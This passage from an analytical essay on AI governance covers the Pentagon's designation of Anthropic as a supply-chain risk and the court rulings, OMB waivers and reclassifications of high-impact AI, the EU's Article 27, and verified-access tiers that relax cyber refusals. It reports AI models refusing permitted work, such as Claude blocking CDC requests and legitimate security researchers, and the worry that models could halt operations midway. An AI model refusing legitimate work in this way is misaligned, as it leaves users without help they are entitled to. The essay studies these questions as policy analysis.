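The paperwork also followed the decision. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. The four-page memo justifying it is dated the following Monday, and he signed the formal determination on Tuesday. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the memo, although the department's regulations assign that assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael was also negotiating Anthropic's contract, and on Wednesday he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". His office also hears officials' reasons for denying data requests and sets up the Barrier Removal Board.

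Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond, and misapplied a law about sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. She struck down the designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

The appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, disagreed about the government's motive and upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It held that the designation came from the company's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk”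 Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The judges had disagreed at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

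Lin and the majority disagreed partly about how much the Secretary must prove. Lin wanted evidence that Anthropic in particular might sabotage its product. The majority left the weighing of risks from a new technology largely to the Secretary, which puts the burden on a vendor that wants to remain a supplier. The same court had leaned that way in April, when it declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing military technology during a war.

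On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the second designation stands until the court acts.

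### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued publicly that decisions about war belong to the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". The argument has force whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits. Congress can change what the military may do, and voters can remove a president, but neither has a say in a vendor's usage policy. A company could rewrite its policy after a takeover or use it to bargain for a better price. If five vendors each had a list of forbidden missions, an officer planning an operation would have to know which vendor's model each piece of software used.

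The government also argued that a vendor's veto could disrupt an operation already under way. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, the burden of justification would have fallen on officers who had only minutes to act. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

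How serious this danger is depends on the kind of limit. A contract clause can't shut anything down. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the result would have been a contract dispute, perhaps months later, and only if Anthropic learned of it.

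A trained refusal is different because it can stop a task halfway through. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model that can't distinguish it from a terrorist is poorly suited to its work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. The episode supports the government's claim that vendors' limits can obstruct legitimate work, but it also suggests that an agency can get a limit changed without expelling the vendor.

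By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing mainly that Anthropic might secretly build its views into a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many vendors could hide something in an update, and that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it. That answer is weaker if the Barrier Removal Board can waive tests, or if testers have only 30 days to finish them, because the department then has to trust its vendors more.

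Under an any-lawful-use clause, the department's own lawyers usually decide first whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and an outsider would have to discover a doubtful use before challenging it. On paper, Anthropic's two limits would have stopped some doubtful uses earlier. But the company could not check whether the department respected the limits, so their practical effect depended on officers reading the contract and choosing to obey it.

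Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, makes a different objection, arguing that under rules like these, oversight itself has to be justified. The January memo closely fits that description. It lists tests and certifications among the places to look for blockers, gives officials a week to defend a refusal, and calls for monthly evidence of speed. An official who thinks a tool isn't ready has to make the case against it, as engineers had to argue against launching Challenger the night before the launch.

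Hegseth could reply that somebody always carries the burden of justification, and that before 2026 an official could hold up a useful tool for a year without explaining why. He could add that soldiers may die because a better system was stuck in review. This is a fair point, and it best supports the seven-day rule, because a records officer with a good reason for a delay can usually write it down in a week. The waivers are harder to defend this way, because if people who delay AI owe the department a reason, people who skip a test do too.

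Tillipman's objection and the government's case for democratic control can both be right. Someone can believe that elected officials, not vendors, should decide how the military uses AI, and still want those officials to explain in writing why they waived a safety test. An any-lawful-use clause doesn't require the department to make its own testers justify themselves. Tillipman's objection applies much less to GSA's final clause, under which the vendor has to report weaker guardrails and the agency can stop using a tool without proving anything. GSA seems to have listened to Tillipman on at least one technical point, since Will notes that GSA's definition of sensitive information about the government's use of AI resembles one Tillipman proposed in July.

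### What took Claude's place

Anthropic lost defence work because of the new terms, but less of it than the announcements suggested. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the courts that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. They added that the designation under the first law wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in the spring.

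Civilian agencies cut off or turned down Claude because of an order, not because its use was burdensome to justify. GSA and the government's personnel office cut it off on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was doing the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude on the Saturday in between. A lighter memo requirement would not have helped staff there who preferred Claude, because its use was prohibited. These agencies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of uneven burdens.

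Whether the replacements were less constrained depends on whether the limits in question are in the usage policy or in the model's behavior. A vendor that accepts any lawful use has a looser usage policy than Anthropic's, but its model might still refuse more often. The software didn't enforce the two contract limits on Claude, so removing them would have changed what officers were allowed to do with Claude but not its answers.

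OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Lin's order describes a press report of an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's business, while OpenAI and the department had their own reasons to make the arrangement sound safe. If the layer worked, OpenAI's product may have had a guardrail that the military version of Claude lacked, since Claude's monitoring there could score a risky request but not block it. The department would then have exchanged a contractual limit for a technical one, and it isn't obvious which constrains an officer more.

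The order mentions one other replacement, by a company that had paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year and switched to a competing model for a contract with the FDA. The new model could have been more permissive, more cautious or about the same.

To find out, somebody would have to give Claude and its replacements the same requests, count the refusals, and look for uses of the replacements that Anthropic's policy would have forbidden. The department is well placed to compare refusals because it already compares each new Claude model's answers with a baseline before approving it. Looking for the forbidden uses would require access to records of military and intelligence work that outsiders rarely see.

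Hegseth wanted AI without vendors' limits, gave reasons in public, and wrote rules to get it. The department had also demanded "all lawful uses" from Anthropic before the memo existed. Since its leaders already had this preference, even a clear difference between the tools would not show that the burden led the department to a choice it would otherwise have rejected. Any distortion is more likely among lower-level records officers and testers, who might have been more cautious if refusing had taken no more explaining than approving. Their seven-day justifications, if the department keeps them, would be the best evidence of how often that happens.

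## Governance that shifts the burden, and the evidence for it

Hegseth's memo put the burden of justification on officials who wanted to slow AI down. Institutions can also use the burden to encourage caution. They can require people to give reasons before using a riskier tool or skipping a safeguard, or let them use a safer tool with almost no explanation. Evidence that this works is thin. Several of the rules are new, and the European Union has postponed one of the most ambitious until December 2027.

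### Quick approval for a well-constrained tool

The first county office ended up with the assistant that opens files on its own because choosing the more cautious one required a memo. A fast track would remove that requirement. The IT department would publish the limits a tool must have, such as a permission check before it opens a case file and a contract that bars the vendor from training models on claimants' data. A caseworker who wants a tool with those limits would send a short request, and a reviewer would have, say, ten working days to approve it or justify a refusal, which shifts most of the burden of justification to the reviewer.

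The effect of a review deadline depends largely on what happens when the reviewer misses it. If silence counts as approval, an overworked reviewer approves tools without reading the requests, and a reviewer with vague doubts has ten days to prove them. Thiokol's engineers had to do the same in one evening. If late requests go to the reviewer's manager instead, the reviewer still has a reason to hurry, but no tool goes live without being examined.

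In the county example, we calculated that dropping the memo for the cautious assistant was enough to make the caseworker switch back from the unapproved chatbot. How often this happens in practice is unclear, because no organisation seems to have published counts of unapproved use from before and after it made approval faster. Several of the Australian infrastructure operators supplied an official tool and found some staff still using public chatbots, so a fast track probably wouldn't end unapproved use, though it might reduce it. An employer could measure the effect by speeding up approval in a randomly chosen half of its departments and surveying staff anonymously in all of them, since network logs alone would miss use on personal phones.

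American federal agencies have a partial version of this. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them to streamline approvals for closely related AI uses that carry similar risks. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets them report twenty kinds of everyday use together, such as drafting documents and sorting email, instead of describing each one. Neither rule gives the reviewer a deadline.

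A tool can change the day after it passes a ten-day review. Microsoft gave administrators only about a month's notice before it turned on another company's models inside Copilot. A fast approval should therefore lapse when the vendor loosens the tool's limits. For that to work, the vendor has to report the change, as GSA's contract clause now requires for weakened guardrails. Ten days also leaves little time for testing. A reviewer can confirm in an afternoon that an assistant asks before opening a file, but checking whether it treats claimants fairly takes much longer, so the fast track suits only tools whose important limits are easy to check.

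### Reasons for approving and for refusing

Hegseth's memo requires an explanation only from officials who refuse to release data, while the antibiotic trial required one only from clinicians who prescribed. A rule could instead require whoever makes the decision to explain it in a few sentences either way, and to send the explanation to a reader outside the team who can ask questions. A manager who approves an AI tool would explain why its risks are acceptable, and one who refuses a tool would explain what staff are supposed to use in the meantime, since they may otherwise use a public chatbot.

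Federal agencies have part of this arrangement for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefits claims, diagnose patients or assess defendants for pretrial release is high-impact. Before deploying such a tool, an agency has to write an assessment that compares it with the existing process and covers the effects of both using and not using AI. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool then looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk sees that reviewer's comments before signing, while an official who rejects the tool doesn't have to sign anything.

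The evidence for having an outsider read the reasons is indirect. In the antibiotic trial, prescribing fell when reasons were visible, whereas hospital staff who apparently expected no one to read their reasons dismissed drug alerts by typing "CCCC". Neither study varied who read the reasons or asked for reasons from both sides.

Agencies may also find the independent review the easiest part of the process to skip. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that NASA claimed to have the proper guardrails for its one high-impact use, although its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but finding a qualified reviewer with no stake in the project is probably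 harder than completing a form.

Asking both sides for reasons also means more writing, which can push some staff to a chatbot they can use without writing a memo. The stakes vary too. Refusing a drafting tool for two weeks rarely hurts anyone, but a faulty benefits tool could cut off payments to people who depend on them. An institution could reasonably ask for three sentences about the drafting tool, whether it is approved or refused, and three pages about the benefits tool.

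### Waivers that need renewing and publishing

Every institution needs a way to skip a safeguard that makes no sense in a particular case. But the exception risks becoming permanent, as it nearly did when Mulloy kept waiving the launch restriction on the shuttle's boosters. The federal rules for high-impact AI are meant to make that harder.

In memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB gave agencies a year to adopt seven practices for high-impact AI or safely stop using it:

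- testing the tool before deployment
- completing the written assessment of its effects
- monitoring it for problems afterwards
- training the people who operate it
- keeping it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- giving people affected by its decisions a human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
- taking feedback from users and the public

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one of these practices, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer must assess the risks of the specific system and determine in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports the waiver and the evidence for it to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary with the reasons. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, but waivers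 have no final date, so the strictness of the renewal depends on the officer. Individual agencies can set stricter rules, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

When the year ended on April 3, 2026, agencies had barely used waivers. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and described the Energy Department as one of the few using a waiver, for its Los Alamos tool. The others had not necessarily adopted all seven practices, because there were two other ways to avoid them.

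| Way out | What the agency has to do | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer writes a determination, certifies it yearly, reports it to OMB and publishes the reasons | The Los Alamos document search tool |
| Finding that the use isn't high-impact | For uses presumed high-impact, an official writes to the Chief AI Officer, and the agency publishes a summary | Two Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency; a traveller identity tool at Customs and Border Protection |
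| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer certifies a trial of limited scale and duration, and applies the practices where practicable | A licence plate tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement |

Some of these reclassifications were probably correct, since staff who use Copilot to write documents are not usually deciding anybody's rights. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded its traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained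 that once the department decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner".

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory and another 110 that were presumed high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Uneven burdens would produce this pattern, since an official who wants to avoid a safeguard will probably choose the way out that requires the least explanation. A finding that a presumed use isn't high-impact is also supposed to have a published reason, but OMB's list of inventory fields has no place for one. The pattern also fits a more innocent explanation, that agencies classified their tools hastily at first and looked more carefully as the deadline approached. Requiring the same published reason for all three ways out would make it easier to tell careful findings from convenient ones.

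Agencies withdrew some tools around the time of the deadline. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. By July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. The agency may have dropped it for other reasons, and a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that it hadn't worked well. Still, these withdrawals are the best sign so far that requiring agencies to document safeguards changes which AI tools they keep.

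A sceptic can point out that Chief AI Officers grant the waivers, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the same memo describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". Officials who ask for a waiver know what these officers want, so Tetlock would expect them to reason less carefully. Agencies also report on themselves. Only one of the nine safeguard questions in the inventory for deployed high-impact uses calls for a written answer, so an agency can report that it tested a tool without describing the test.

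### Assessment before deployment

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act will require many institutions to assess a high-risk AI system before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The institution has to write down how it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI. The institution has to give reasons, but it can use the system without persuading the authority to agree.

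This duty was to start on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Other high-risk duties, for AI built into products such as medical devices, will start on August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to institutions that use AI as well as the companies that make it. There will therefore be no results for at least another year.

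The same amendment made the assessment easier to complete. An institution can refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. But this could also let a hospital finish the assessment without anyone thinking about the patients. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so a country that finds the questionnaire too shallow could require stricter scrutiny from its own authorities.

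A separate rule in the amendment favours older systems. During a grace period, a vendor can keep selling a high-risk system already on the market without meeting the new requirements, but a significant change to the design makes the full requirements apply. A vendor considering a major safety redesign therefore has a reason to keep the old version unchanged.

Canada has more experience because its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound federal departments since 2020. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring heavier duties, such as peer review and having a person make the final decision, and the department must publish the assessment results. Because the department assesses its own system, it has the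 same incentive to understate the impact as an American agency deciding what counts as high-impact. The published assessments also can't show how many projects a department dropped or redesigned because of a high score, since a project that never launches has no final result to publish.

Other proposals would put the burden on developers. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argue that high-risk AI should be unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would decide whether to license it, and the developer's justification, or a summary of it, would be public. They argue mainly that checks before deployment can prevent harm, whereas fines and lawsuits usually come after it. They add that when regulators act late, banning a tool and allowing it can both hurt people.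 In 2023, Italy's data protection authority prohibited ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were warranted, but many users who had come to rely on the chatbots were distressed.

The makers of general chatbots mostly avoid FDA review by disclaiming any medical purpose, and licences that depended on a developer's stated purpose would have the same gap. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that regulators might begin by requiring proof of fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. That threshold would cover a popular chatbot whatever its maker said it was for, but a million people would already be using it, and a regulator who found it unsafe would face the same choice as Italy's regulator did.

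### Verified access to models that refuse less

AI that finds security flaws helps both companies that need to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cybersecurity work for this reason. Verified access moves the burden to users, who have to show who they are and what they want the model for. In return, the vendor relaxes some refusals.

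OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how this worked in May 2026. A user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in common web software to check that a fix worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 flagged the request or offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version of the software is installed. The version for verified users wrote the attack but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group who had passed stronger checks, would run it. Even verified users could not get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

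OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Because the two models differ little in capability, the programme is unusually useful for studying whether burdens of justification affect the choice of less constrained tools. OpenAI could measure that effect directly by shortening the application for a random half of interested customers and comparing how many in each half end up with the permissive model.

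Verification has spread quickly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI reorganised access in August into two tiers, one that removes some guardrails and one that gives access to specialised security models. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October. Organisations on its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, and customers on individual and small-team plans are eligible for Defense Access, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Even the permissive models have some limits. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI trained its November security model to be more cautious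 about users' intent.

Verified users get a model with fewer refusals, but it can come with tighter institutional controls than the public version. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as one in which users accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Anthropic still applies its whole usage policy and can narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI requires stronger account security, since a stolen account would give a criminal access to the permissive model, and may restrict customers whose conversations it can't see.

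So far the evidence that verification works is mostly anecdotal. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude was blocking legitimate security researchers, who sometimes had to restart their sessions because of something earlier in the conversation. One called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". Anthropic had a form for requesting an exemption. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked and Anthropic approved about three hours later. In that account the block was correct, but approval seemed to favour people with published work and a known organisation behind them. A student or freelancer with equally good intentions may find them harder to prove. OpenAI's two announcements don't report how many applicants it turned away or how often verified users misused a model.

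Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that a vendor's decision to admit a customer doesn't show that the customer is ready to use the model safely. A vendor can verify a security engineer's identity and still know little about whether the engineer's employer has limited which systems the model can reach. Verified access therefore can't replace the employer's own controls, though a buyer might treat the vendor's approval as a substitute. Employees may similarly assume that their employer examined a tool that the vendor switched on.

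### Routine, concealment and delay

Critics of rules like these object that paperwork becomes routine, that bans lead people to hide their AI use, and that delay also harms people. The measures differ in how well they deal with each objection.

| Measure | Routine paperwork | Use out of sight | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | Helps, by asking for less writing | Helps, if the tool is good enough | Helps |
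| Reasons for both decisions | Helps only if somebody reads them | May worsen it if the memos are long | Helps, because refusers have to explain themselves |
| Published waivers | Helps, if every way out needs a reason | Little effect | Helps where a safeguard would itself do harm |
| Assessment before deployment | Vulnerable, especially with templates | May worsen it | Worsens it |
| Verified access | Helps, because the vendor can check identity as well as read reasons | Helps people who qualify | Depends on how quickly the vendor decides |

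Publishing reasons lets outsiders notice when they become empty. Homeland Security's January and July inventories were both public, so FedScoop and the Center for Democracy & Technology could compare them and find the missing explanations. But this check works only if somebody makes the comparison, and a reporter is more likely to examine an immigration agency than a county benefits office.

Bans could plausibly push AI use out of sight, but this is hard to establish. The Melbourne survey's figures on bans cover only people who still use AI, and the Australian managers disagreed about whether blocking works. Bans probably stop some people from using AI and lead others to hide their use, but neither study shows which group is larger. An employer that supplies a good alternative before banning anything gives staff less reason to hide what they use.

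The objection about delay is a serious one, because people who have to account for a new risk can be too cautious, as in Tetlock and Boettger's drug experiment. M-25-21 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to consider the effects of not using AI and letting them waive a practice that would make people less safe. But delaying a safeguard can also hurt people. The EU's postponement gives public bodies there another 16 months in which they can start using a high-risk system to decide who gets benefits without the AI Act requiring them to first write down how it might harm the people affected.
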